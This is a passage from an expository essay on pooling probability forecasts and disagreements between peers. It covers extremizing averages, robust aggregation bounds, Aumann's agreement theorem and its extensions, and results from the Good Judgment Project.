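Now suppose that one of the two loans was the same for both experts. The expert who says 75% saw two defaults, so the shared loan defaulted. The other expert saw that default and one loan that was repaid. Together they saw three loans, two of which defaulted, so the right answer is 60%. The decision-maker should therefore move the average toward 50%. If both experts say 75%, the decision-maker should still extremize, but to 80% instead of 83%.

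In the other examples too, when the experts share more information, the decision-maker should extremize less and should move the average back toward the base rate for a wider range of reports. But moving back can be right even when the experts share nothing. In an example about whether a new product will make a profit, the base rate is 19%. If two independent experts say 36% and 10%, the average is 23% and the right answer is 21%, because 10% is stronger evidence against a profit than its distance from 19% suggests. Extremizing every average by a fixed amount will therefore sometimes be wrong even for independent experts.

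### Combining reports without knowing the baseline

All these methods need some knowledge of the prior or of how the evidence overlaps. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, ask what someone can do with the reports alone. They had found three reputable forecasts of the chance of rain in Tel Aviv one Friday, 60%, 77% and 90%, with no information about how the forecasters had arrived at them.

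They judge a rule for combining forecasts by its squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. They compare the rule with an ideal forecaster who knows the prior and how the signals arise, and has seen all the signals. The rule's regret is its expected squared error minus the ideal forecaster's, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret across the situations under consideration. Regret also equals the expected squared distance between the rule's forecast and the ideal forecaster's, so a regret of 0.01 corresponds to a typical distance of 10 percentage points.

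Averaging two reports has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, even if the signals are conditionally independent. The worst case occurs when the prior is one half, one person knows nothing and the other knows the answer. The average is then 25% or 75% instead of 0% or 100%.

Arieli and colleagues do better by using the average as a guess at the prior and then applying the product rule. If the signals are conditionally independent, the worst-case regret is 0.0260, and they prove that no rule can get below about 0.0225. Suppose two people each report 50%. If the prior is 19%, each has found evidence for the claim, and the product rule gives 81%. If the prior is 81%, the rule gives 19%. Someone who sees only the reports can't tell these cases apart and can do no better than to stay at 50%.

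Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, come very close to this limit by adding the two log-odds and multiplying the total by 0.5168, which holds the worst-case regret to about 0.0226. Because the multiplier is so close to one half, the rule nearly averages the log-odds. Two reports of 80% become 80.7%, and the two doctors' reports of 97% and 96% become 96.9%, whereas the product rule with a baseline of one half gave 99.9%. The rule gives up nearly all the synergy because it has to allow for every possible baseline. If the baseline had been 99%, for example, the doctors' reports would have justified only 89%. A rule like this is therefore suitable only if you have no idea of the baseline.

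These figures assume that the signals bear directly on whether the claim is true. Chen and colleagues also consider signals about an underlying chance, as with the coin from the urn, where the person combining the reports doesn't know the possible chances. This problem is slightly harder. No rule can get below 0.0234, and a multiplier of 0.585 achieves 0.0255.

If the signals can depend on each other in any way, the worst-case regret is 0.25. You can achieve that by always answering 50%, because the squared error is then 0.25 whatever happens. Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule does better, using a case like the two matching coins. Both people always report 50%, so their reports contain no information, but their signals together settle the question. They also show that the limit is the same if the comparison is with someone who knows how the signals arise but sees only the reports,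 so it doesn't depend on the ideal forecaster's advantage of seeing the signals.

| What you know about two people's evidence | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| The prior, and that the signals are conditionally independent | 0 |
| Only that the signals are conditionally independent | about 0.0226 |
| Only the prior | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.25 |

With two people, knowing how their evidence is related protects you much more than knowing the prior. A regret of 0.0226 corresponds to a typical distance of 15 percentage points from the ideal forecast, and a regret of 0.25 to a distance of 50. You can get this protection even if the signals aren't independent. If you know that one person has seen everything the other has, but not which one, you can hold the worst-case regret to 0.0225 by using Arieli and colleagues' weighted average, which favors the report closer to 0 or 1.

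Arbitrary dependence is so damaging because you can't tell from the reports alone which way to correct for it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) gives the example of medical tests, which may tend to produce false positives together or may complement each other by detecting different subtypes of a disease. Still, 0.25 is a limit for the worst case, and few real pairs of people are like the matching coins.

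The prior matters much more as the number of people grows. In a case based on one of Arieli and colleagues' examples, 100 people have conditionally independent evidence, and 75 of them report 75% while 25 report 25%. If the prior is 50%, the claim is almost certainly true. If the prior is 70%, the claim is almost certainly false, because 75% is barely above the prior and 25% is far below it. Arieli and colleagues prove that if the prior is unknown, the worst-case regret approaches 0.25 as the number of independent people increases.

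You can sometimes work out the dependence from what you know about how each person forecasts. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies experts who each fail to distinguish some cases. For example, there might be three equally common types of patient. One doctor can't tell the first type from the second and gives both a 30% risk of a disease. Another gives the first type 10% but can't tell the second from the third, and gives both 60%. If both doctors are calibrated, the second type's risk must be 50%, because the average of 10% and 50% is 30%. When the doctors say 30% and 60% about the same patient, the patient must be the second type, so the right answer is 50%.

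A long record of forecasts can help even if you never learn the outcomes. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which two calibrated forecasters state the chance of rain every day. For the first third of the period, Expert 1 says 1/3 and Expert 2 says 2/3. For the middle third, both say 1/3. For the last third, Expert 1 says 2/3 and Expert 2 says 1/3. Expert 1 says 2/3 only in the last third, so it must rain on two-thirds of those days. Expert 2 says 1/3 throughout the middle and last thirds, so it must rain on a third of those days overall. The last third already contains that many rainy days, so it never rains in the middle third.

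Two reports of 1/3 therefore mean that there will be no rain. Averaging would give 33%, and the product rule with the correct base rate of 4/9 would give 24%. Records are usually less informative. Guo and colleagues show how to choose the action with the best guaranteed result when several answers fit the record. With the matching coins, a record of credences would not help, because both people always report 50%.

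## Exchanging credences again to tell private evidence from different priors

Two people who can talk can revise their credences and report them again, whereas someone who combines forecasts from a distance usually gets only one number from each person. If their new credences agree, private evidence may be enough to explain why they first differed, but if they still disagree, they may have started from different priors.

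### What a second report adds

One exchange of credences is enough if you and a peer share a known baseline and your private signals are conditionally independent, because you can then both use the product rule to reach the same credence. A second report helps when you can't tell from the first what the other person has seen.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) gives an example with a coin. You and a peer start with a uniform prior over its possible biases, and each of you tosses it in private. You get three heads in four tosses and the peer gets one head in four, so your credence that the next toss will land heads is 2/3 and the peer's is 1/3. But your credence would also be 2/3 if you had tossed the coin once and got heads, and the peer's would also be 1/3 after a single tail. If neither of you knows how many tosses the other made, you can't tell how much weight to give the other's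 credence.

For example, suppose you both know that each person made either one toss or four, with equal probability. When the peer reports 1/3, you think a single tail is the more likely explanation, and you move to 55%. The peer reasons the same way about your 2/3 and moves to 45%. You then both report again. A peer who had made only one toss would now be at 52%, so when you hear 45%, you know the peer made four. The peer can infer the same about you from your 55%. The second reports therefore reveal how much evidence each of you has, which the first reports did not. You now both know there were four heads in eight tosses, and you both move to 50%.

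### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. People have a common prior if, before either gets any evidence, they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world. A state includes everything relevant, such as whether the claim is true and what each person will see. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. For example, if two people watch something happen and see each other watching, it becomes common knowledge.

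The theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Their evidence can be completely different, and neither has to know the other's evidence.

In the proof, each person's evidence divides the possible states into cells. You learn which of your cells contains the true state, but you can't tell the states within that cell apart. Let *P* be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and consists of whole cells for both people. The facts that are common knowledge are exactly those that hold throughout *P*. So if your credence of *q* is common knowledge, you would have credence *q* in each of your cells within *P*. The probability of the claim given *P* is a weighted mean of your credences in those cells, so it is also *q*. By the same argument, it equals the peer's credence, so the two credences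 must be equal. Aumann says the result is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

The theorem fails if the two people merely know each other's credences. Aumann gives a case with four equally likely states, in which the claim is true in states 1 and 4. You can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the peer can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. If the true state is 1, your credence is 1/2 and the peer's is 1/3. You know the peer's credence because it would also be 1/3 in state 2, and the peer knows yours because it is 1/2 in every state. But the peer thinks the state might be 3, where you would not know whether the peer's credence was 1/3 or 1.

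If the peer now says "1/3", you learn nothing new about the state. But if the state had been 3, you would have learned that it was not 4, and your credence would have dropped to 0. So when you say "1/2" again, the peer can rule out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

### Repeating the exchange

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) describe a general procedure they introduced in 1982. Two people with a common prior take turns stating their credences in a claim. After each statement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have stated a different credence. They proved that if there are finitely many possible states, the credences stop changing after finitely many steps, and the two people then agree.

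Their 1982 example has nine equally likely states, and the claim is true in states 3 and 4. Call the two people Ana and Ben. Ana's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1. Suppose they announce their credences simultaneously in each round.

| Round | Ana's credence | Ben's credence | States not publicly ruled out afterwards |
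|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Ana would have said 0 in states 7 to 9, and Ben would have said 0 in states 5 to 9, so the first round leaves only states 1 to 4. Ana already knew that the state was 1, 2 or 3, and Ben already knew that it was 1, 2, 3 or 4, so both repeat what they said. But Ana's second "1/3" is more informative than her first. If the state had been 4, she would have learned that from Ben's first report and would now have said 1. Ben therefore rules out state 4 and moves to 1/3.

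Ana never changes her credence because she already knows everything Ben knows, though after two rounds a bystander might have thought they were both being stubborn. The product rule fails here for the same reason. Both reports are above the prior of 2/9, so the rule gives 64%, but the right answer is 1/3. Repeating the exchange works even when the evidence overlaps, provided both people know how the cells are arranged.

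Two people can repeat different credences for much longer than this. For any number of repetitions, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which two people keep repeating different numbers until the second person suddenly adopts the first person's number. They also prove that any finite sequence of credences could be the start of a rational exchange, except that if someone says 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, two people agree on 1/4 for four statements in a row and then both move to 3/4. They build these cases by adding possible states in which the next speaker would have been certain. When that speaker instead gives an intermediate credence, the listener can rule those states out, even if the number hasn't changed.

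### How long agreement takes

If the exchange could take a lifetime, the theorem would have little bearing on actual disagreements. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that this was the problem, but proved that a fairly short exchange is enough for approximate agreement. For two people with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of messages they need is at most a constant times

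1 / (δε²)

To have a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 percentage points, for example, they need at most some fixed multiple of 1,000 messages. Halving the permitted gap multiplies the bound by four. The bound doesn't depend on how much either person knows, and it still holds if each message is only two bits instead of an exact credence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this kind to people estimating several quantities at once.

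Calculating the updates is much harder than exchanging credences. Aaronson gives a method for people with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesians, but the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that the method isn't practical.

Aaronson also gives an example in which Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice gives them 90%. If Bob and Alice are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, someone who has heard only Alice's 90% should expect Bob's next credence to be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% we might expect him to move to out of respect for Alice. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else Bob knows.

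Aaronson's claim that this holds for Alice's own expectation is too strong. In the nine-state example, Ana says 1/3 while knowing that Ben will reply 1/2. The correct result is that Ben's replies average 1/3 over the six states in which Ana would say 1/3, since he replies 1/2 in four of them and 0 in the other two. You could use this as a test if you had a long record of exchanges with a peer. If the peer's replies averaged 30% over the many times you said 90%, the peer was not treating you as an honest Bayesian with the same prior.

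### Agreement without pooled evidence

People can know that they agree while still holding private evidence that would change both their minds if they shared it. The two people with the matching coins could repeat their credences forever without learning anything. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper of that name, gives a version in which two people each roll a fair die in private and consider whether they rolled the same number.

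According to the review, such cases are rare in one sense, because a player's credence reveals the roll if the dice are slightly uneven, with a different probability for each face. But in the review's example these probabilities are all between 16.4% and 17.0%, so people who round their credences to the nearest five percentage points would still learn nothing.

The review gives another example that is closer to ordinary life. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% toward heads or 90% toward tails, and someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the tosses, chosen at random, and don't know whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both have a credence of 90% that the coin favors heads. After comparing credences they both move to 94%, and exchanging credences again changes nothing. But if they told each other which toss they had seen, they would move from this compromise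 to 90% if it was the same toss, or to 99% if it was not.

### What lasting disagreement can tell you

Honest Bayesians who satisfy all of Aumann's assumptions can't have a lasting disagreement that is common knowledge. If you and a peer seem to have one, you may have different priors, or you may disagree about how strongly some evidence supports the claim. In Aumann's framework, a disagreement about the strength of evidence is also a difference in priors, because a state includes the evidence people see. In practice it helps to separate the two, since people can start with the same credence in a claim and still assign different likelihood ratios to the same document. It's also possible that one of you distrusts the other's honesty or competence, or that one of you has made a mistake.

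We can't tell from the theorem which of these is the cause. Aumann noted that people who respect each other often disagree strongly, and that this might be evidence against common priors. He thought it inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring unwelcome information. Morris (1995) calls this perhaps the most compelling argument against the common prior assumption, because people with common priors could not disagree in public, and people plainly do.

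In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman replies that Aumann's proof needs four further assumptions. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by conditionalization, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that both update only on truths. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions allows people who share a prior to have common knowledge of different credences. Two scientists with the same training might respond to evidence in the same way without either being sure that the other does. Their public disagreement would then not be evidence that their priors differ.

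The exchange may also be unfinished. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, Wei Dai points out that honest people with a common prior can rationally disagree until the exchange is complete, and that completing it requires long chains of inference about what the other person must have seen. One error can ruin the chain. For most pairs of people, an unfinished exchange is a more likely explanation for disagreement than different priors, at least until they have told each other their evidence. If they have discussed their evidence at length and still disagree, as has happened in some organized discussions of AI risk, different priors or likelihoods become more plausible.

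Different priors could explain almost any disagreement, so you need some independent sign of them before you treat them as the cause. *Learning under Diverse World Views* finds that if people's priors can differ without limit, Bayesian theory puts few limits on what they end up believing, even after they have received all the information.

### When the peer's prior is different or unknown

A second report can reveal that your priors differ. Suppose your prior was 10% and the peer's was 25%, but each of you assumes the other shared your prior. After seeing private evidence, you report 20% and the peer reports 30%. You each multiply the reported odds, 1/4 and 3/7, to get 3/28. You then divide by your prior odds of 1/9 and move to 49%, while the peer divides by 1/3 and moves to 24%. If you know the peer used the product rule, you can divide 3/28 by the peer's new odds of 9/28 to get the prior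 odds they assumed, which are 1/3, or 25%.

You can now correct the mistake by dividing the peer's odds by the peer's own prior odds, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.29. Applying this to your 20% gives 24%. The peer should likewise divide your odds by your prior odds, and moves to 49%. You and the peer have swapped credences, and this time neither of you has reason to move again. You have pooled all your evidence, and the peer's odds are still three times yours, as they were before either of you had evidence. As long as you agree about likelihood ratios, no further evidence you share will change that factor.

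A peer who uses a different rule, or who underreacts, could also have replied with 24%, so it is safer to ask what the prior was.

If you can't find out the peer's prior, you can't divide by it. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that using Upco on your two credences anyway gives the same result as combining your priors with Upco and then updating on all the evidence. In this example, Upco combines the priors of 10% and 25% into less than 4%, and your joint evidence then raises this to just under 10%. You both end up with the same credence only because you have both taken on this new prior. That credence is lower than either report, although each of you had found evidence for the claim.

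Pettigrew and Weisberg think this is acceptable if you regard the peer's prior as a sign of insight you lack. More exactly, if you had learned the peer's prior before either of you saw any evidence, you should have been willing to combine it with your own by Upco. That makes sense if the peer's low prior reflects experience you don't have. But if both priors came from the same published base rate, you would be counting that rate twice.

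This bears on whether there is only one rational prior. The uniqueness thesis is that any body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to a claim, and permissivists deny it. Dogramaci and Horowitz gave a social argument for uniqueness in 2016. If everyone interprets evidence the same way, people can investigate separately and then rely on each other's conclusions without going through all the evidence again.

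Pettigrew and Weisberg point out a gap in this form of the argument. You can't just adopt your friend's belief, because your friend's evidence may support a conclusion that your combined evidence does not. They fill the gap with Upco, which combines both bodies of evidence if everyone starts with a uniform prior over hypotheses about chances. This also suggests that everyone should share the uniform prior, because it leaves nothing to divide out.

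But convenience is a weak reason to think that only one prior is rational. People with different priors can also recover each other's evidence if they know each other's priors. So the benefits of dividing up the work are a reason to disclose your prior, but not necessarily for everyone to have the same one.

### Whether priors should differ

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that people can't rationally have different priors unless they also disagree about where those priors came from. For example, two astronomers might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and attribute the disagreement to their priors. Hanson asks what each would have thought before having any prior, when it was still open which priors nature would give them, and calls this outlook a pre-prior. People are "pre-rational" if updating their pre-prior on the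 priors that everyone actually received would give them the prior they have.

Suppose the first astronomer's prior for an infinite universe is 80% and the second's is 30%. To be pre-rational, the first astronomer must think an infinite universe is 80% probable given that nature assigned the priors this way, and 30% probable given that nature swapped them. The first astronomer must therefore treat the assignment as evidence about the size of the universe. If the first astronomer thinks the assignment is independent of the size of the universe, the two probabilities must be equal, and so must the two priors.

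It is hard to believe that priors track the truth in this way. If optimism is partly genetic, siblings have the same chance of inheriting it whether or not optimism is warranted. Aaronson makes a similar point by tracing priors back to their causes. If two people got different priors from different teachers, they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the teachers' influence is just more experience to update on. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson starts from the observation that a prior must have come from somewhere.

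*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an objection from Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat this one toss as a guide to how other coins behave, which is absurd. The post's answer is that the robot should revise its belief when it learns where the belief came from. But Hanson doesn't explain what the robot, or a person with an arbitrary prior, should believe instead. A commenter, apparently Hanson, replies that we can discover requirements of rationality one at a time without a complete method for becoming rational.

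The post also questions whether a condition on pre-priors can constrain people who don't have any. Another objection in the discussion, attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so a flaw in the process that produced your prior doesn't automatically require you to give up that prior.

These objections make it doubtful that Hanson has proved that priors must be the same. But when a difference remains, his argument gives you good reason to ask whether whatever shaped your prior was more reliable than whatever shaped the peer's. If you have a reason to think it was, such as years of work in the field, that reason is evidence you can share with the peer. If you don't, you have no obvious ground for preferring your own prior, although it is still unclear how far you should move.

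### Meeting the same peer twice

You can also count evidence twice by pooling with the same person more than once. Suppose you and a peer start at 50%, and each of you finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. You both go to 75%, and when you meet you both move to 90%. Each of you then finds new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which takes you both to about 95%. If you apply Upco again, you get 99.7% instead of the correct 97.3%, because both credences already include the evidence from your first meeting and Upco counts it twice. Even if neither of you had found anything new, applying Upco at the second meeting would have taken you from 90% to 98.8%.

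Pettigrew and Weisberg divide out the extra copy by using the credence you agreed on at the first meeting as the baseline for the second. Here the baseline odds are 9, you and the peer each now have odds of 18, and 18 × 18 / 9 = 36, which is 97.3%. If you and the peer have different priors, you may have left the first meeting with different credences. You should then divide the peer's new odds by the peer's odds at the end of that meeting, so that you count only the change since then.

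To use this method, you have to remember each peer's last credence in every claim you discussed. Pettigrew and Weisberg aren't sure that this is too demanding, because people do notice when they hear an opinion a second time. But they think it weakens the social argument for uniqueness, since sharing a prior saves less work than it first seemed to. The method gets harder to use if you both talk to other people between meetings, because a change in the peer's credence may then be due to someone you have also heard from.

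### Questions that separate shared from private evidence

The simplest approach is to ask the peer what they have seen. Wei Dai thinks people will find it much easier to share information directly than to infer it from a series of credences, and the review of the 1982 paper reaches the same conclusion. When the peer gives a reason, you can check whether it belongs in the baseline. It also helps to ask what the peer believed before seeing the evidence, and how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. You can then tell whether you disagree about the prior or about the strength of the evidence.

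With a large group, it may not be practical to go through everyone's reasons. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the average of the others' estimates. People expect others to know what is widely known but not what they themselves have found out privately, so the predictions help show which part of the estimates comes from shared information.

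Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, show how much one such question can accomplish in a simple model. People estimate the sum of several independent signals, each with a mean of zero. Everyone sees one common signal and one private signal. Suppose you and a peer are estimating how many days late a project will be, compared with a typical project. A schedule you have both read adds 10 days, something only you know adds 4, and something only the peer knows subtracts 3. You report 14 and the peer reports 7. If someone asks you to predict the peer's report, you say 10, because you have no idea whether the peer's private information is good or bad news. Your answer reveals the shared part, which serves as the baseline in the baseline correction, so the combined estimate is 14 + 7 − 10 = 11.

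In larger groups, different subsets of people may share different signals. With *n* people there can be almost 2ⁿ such signals, but Frongillo and colleagues prove that *n* questions are enough to recover their sum. The first person gives an estimate. You then ask each later person how much of the sum they expect to remain after subtracting all the earlier answers, so no answer repeats a signal that an earlier person has seen. If you can ask only *d* of the *n* questions, the best guarantee leaves a share 1 − *d*/*n* of the variance unexplained, which is half for ten people and five questions. The worst-case guarantees for this model are much weaker if you don't ask anyone about other people's answers.

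These results require everyone to know how the signals are distributed, and they apply to quantities that are sums of independent signals. Credences in a claim are harder to handle, because a private signal that favors the claim also makes you expect the peer's signal to favor it. Suppose the baseline is 50% and you and a peer each run a separate test that is 80% accurate. If your test is positive, your credence is 80%, and you should expect the peer's credence to be 61% on average, above the 50% baseline. If both tests are positive and you use 61% as the baseline, you get 91% instead of the correct 94%. With a claim like this, it is better to ask the peer directly what credence your shared evidence alone would support.

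## How the rules perform on real forecasts and how people actually update

When many people forecast the same political event, their average usually becomes more accurate if you move it further from 50%. You would expect this if the forecasters had separate evidence, but it could also happen if they were all underconfident. Most people who hear several numerical forecasts don't settle on an estimate more extreme than the average.

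### Forecasting tournaments

The main tests come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) describes a year in which more than 2,000 people answered dozens of questions about international politics, such as who would win an election in Russia. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three training conditions (no training, probability or scenario analysis) and one of four ways of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw everyone's forecasts, some traded in a prediction market, and some joined teams of 15 to 20 people who explained their forecasts to one another.

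Ungar and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast, averaged here over all the days a question was open. Teams and markets both beat the average of people working alone. The researchers then tried adjusting the averages by giving more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, giving less weight to old forecasts, and pushing the average away from one half. Pushing the average helped most, with taking the median a close second. Of the three adjustments, weighting by test results helped least.

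The push had a strength of between 3 and 4. In the usual version of this adjustment, you raise the odds to the power of the strength, so a strength of 3 moves an average of 70% to 93%. Ungar and colleagues doubt that one strength suits every problem, and suggest that you might not push at all if everyone gives the same forecast. But not pushing would be a mistake if the forecasters had independent evidence.

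*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and found it more accurate than several widely used rules. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues, 2014) corrected each person's forecasts for miscalibration and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with a simple average, and did better on 86% of the problems. Allowing for differences between individuals raised the improvement only to 28.2%. Ungar and colleagues had less success with correcting individual forecasts before combining them, partly because a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds.

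These samples are smaller than the number of forecasters suggests, because a thousand forecasts of one event are all compared with the same outcome. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (Lin and Chen, 2023) lists 69 events for the study by Satopää and colleagues and 87 for *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Suppose a group's average forecast is 80% and you extremize it to 94%. This reduces the squared error only if such events happen more than 87% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Over 20 such events, extremizing would therefore reduce the error if 18 happened but increase it if 17 did.

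### Why averages are too moderate

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why an average of probabilities tends to be too close to one half. The first is random error. Suppose the right answer is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and five people make errors that multiply these odds by 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3 and 9. They report 50%, 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. The errors cancel in log-odds, but the average report is only 82%, because there is more room for error below 90% than above it. Taking the median or averaging the log-odds gives 90%.

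The other reason is that each person is missing some of the group's evidence. If five people with independent evidence all report 70%, the mean, the median and the log-odds average all give 70%, so changing the type of average can't correct this problem. The median avoids the effect of random error but not the effect of missing evidence, so Baron and colleagues suggest using it to help tell the two apart.

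Ungar and colleagues point out that uninformed forecasters can also pull an average toward 50%. If half the group knows enough to say 90% and the other half knows nothing and says 50%, the average is 70%, but the right answer is 90% if the informed half all relied on the same evidence.

Random error and dilution are good reasons to raise an average, but in these examples they don't justify going above the highest report. So when extremizing improves a crowd's average, that is only weak evidence that two people should adopt a credence more extreme than either of theirs.

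Timid forecasters might say 70% about events that happen 85% of the time. Extremizing then improves even one person's forecasts, and the correct probability can be higher than every report even if nobody has private evidence. Ungar and colleagues chose how far to extremize partly by looking at individual forecasts, which they found were too close to one half. Timidity therefore probably explains some of their gain.

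You can distinguish timidity from private evidence by checking how often events happen when individual forecasters say 70%. If the events happen 70% of the time, the forecasters aren't timid. You can also let people share their evidence and forecast again. The new forecasts would still need correcting if people were timid, but not if they were calibrated and had pooled everything they knew.

Lichtendahl and colleagues cite a finding by Tetlock and Gardner that extremizing, or pushing forecasts away from one half, does little for teams of superforecasters, who are good at sharing information. This fits the explanation that extremizing makes up for unshared evidence. But superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters in the tournament, so they may also be less timid than other people. Ungar and colleagues assigned forecasters to teams at random, which allows a fairer comparison. The best forecasts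 in their study came from teams, after the forecasts had been reweighted and extremized. If extremizing contributed to this, the team members may have kept some evidence to themselves, or they may have been timid.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, tried to measure these causes separately. They used four years of the project's data on yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. In their model, forecasts are inaccurate because of bias, noise and lack of information. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities of change that are too high or too low, and noise comes from responding to irrelevant signals.

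One study looked at forecasts that untrained people working alone had made 30 days before each question was settled. Averaging these forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. The net gain was 0.05, on a scale where someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Averaging loses information because it treats every disagreement as error, even when one person knows something that the others don't.

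The researchers also tested a Bayesian method that allows for both noise and private information. With only five forecasts, it did as well as the best kind of average, and it gained more than the averages did as untrained forecasters were added. The method assumes that a larger crowd knows more in total, so it moves further from the common prior as the crowd grows. It improved the use of information as well as reducing noise and bias, which supports the view that the forecasters had separate evidence worth combining. However, the researchers inferred the information, noise and bias from a statistical model because they could not see each person's evidence.

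The forecasters had not reported their priors, so Satopää and colleagues used 50%. They got very similar results with the average forecast on the third day of each question instead. A mistaken baseline may therefore matter less in these tournaments than in the forgery case, where using the wrong baseline changed the answer from 31% to 80%.

### Loan defaults and defective cars

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their rule on forecasts from computer models. One dataset covered 1,056,724 home loans that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted. The other covered 72,983 used cars that the retailer Carvana bought, of which 12.3% were defective. They trained three standard algorithms on each dataset and compared several ways of combining their forecasts, scoring each on records they had held back from the fitting.

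The table shows log scores. A log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averaged over all records, so lower is better.

| Method | Loans | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Average with fitted weights, then a beta transformation | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
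| Logit aggregator | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' rule | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Their rule did best on both sets, by a small margin. Compared with the equal-weight average, it raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes from 79.1% to 79.2% for loans and from 74.3% to 74.6% for cars. Fitting the weights alone produced more than 80% of this improvement, mostly by giving more weight to the best algorithm.

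The beta transformation, a common way to extremize an average, made the weighted average worse in both tests. On the loans, it made it worse than even the equal-weight average. All three algorithms had the same 20 facts about each loan or 34 about each car, so none had private data. They differed only in how they interpreted those facts, which left little for extremizing to recover.

The best rule moved the average further from the base rate in about 80% of cases. When the average lies between the base rate and one half, as with rain in Phoenix, a rule that extremizes from one half would instead move it toward the base rate.

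### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Simple averages have beaten more sophisticated methods so often that, according to Lin and Chen, researchers call this the "forecast combination puzzle". A common explanation is that there is too little data to learn a better rule. Lin and Chen show that if each of *n* experts sees one of *m* possible signals, the number of past cases you need to learn the best rule grows at least as fast as *m* to the power *n* − 2. With ten possible signals, each extra expert multiplies this minimum by ten.

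You need most of those cases to learn how the experts' signals depend on one another. If the signals are conditionally independent, the best rule is the product rule and you only need to learn the prior, so the number of cases doesn't have to grow with the number of experts. The tournament researchers also had only one or a few parameters to fit, which let them improve on an average with relatively few events.

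Averages also do well because people often make mistakes with Bayes' rule. Kong and colleagues tested this with 291 people recruited online. They told each participant the chance that a ball would come from the left box or the right box, and how many red and blue balls each box contained. The participants then estimated the chance that a ball of a given color had come from the left box.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of choosing the left box, and 80% of the balls in it are red, compared with 20% in the right box. If a ball drawn from the chosen box is red, the chance that it came from the left box is 63%. Ignoring the base rate gives 80%, and ignoring the ball's color gives 30%.

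Only 12% of the participants' answers agreed with Bayes' rule. In about 5%, participants ignored the base rate completely, and in another 25% they gave it too little weight. The other 57% were outside the range between the Bayesian answer and the answer you get by ignoring the base rate. About 19% of all answers were equal to the base rate.

Kong and colleagues then paired answers from different people as if each had seen a separate ball from the same box, which made the signals conditionally independent. The simple average was more accurate than the rules designed to correct for the base rate. But those rules used a base rate estimated from the average of the two answers, so this comparison did not test the product rule with a known base rate. When the researchers replaced people's answers with correct Bayesian ones, the simple average was no longer the most accurate. It was also less accurate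 than some of the other rules when the researchers used only answers that gave the base rate too little weight.

The product rule would sometimes go wrong even if we knew the base rate, because dividing by the base rate is a mistake when the reports leave it out, as with Jane's doctors. If two people each see a red ball in the example above and both say 80%, the product rule gives 97%. The right answer is 87%, so the average of 80% is closer.

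### How people combine other people's forecasts

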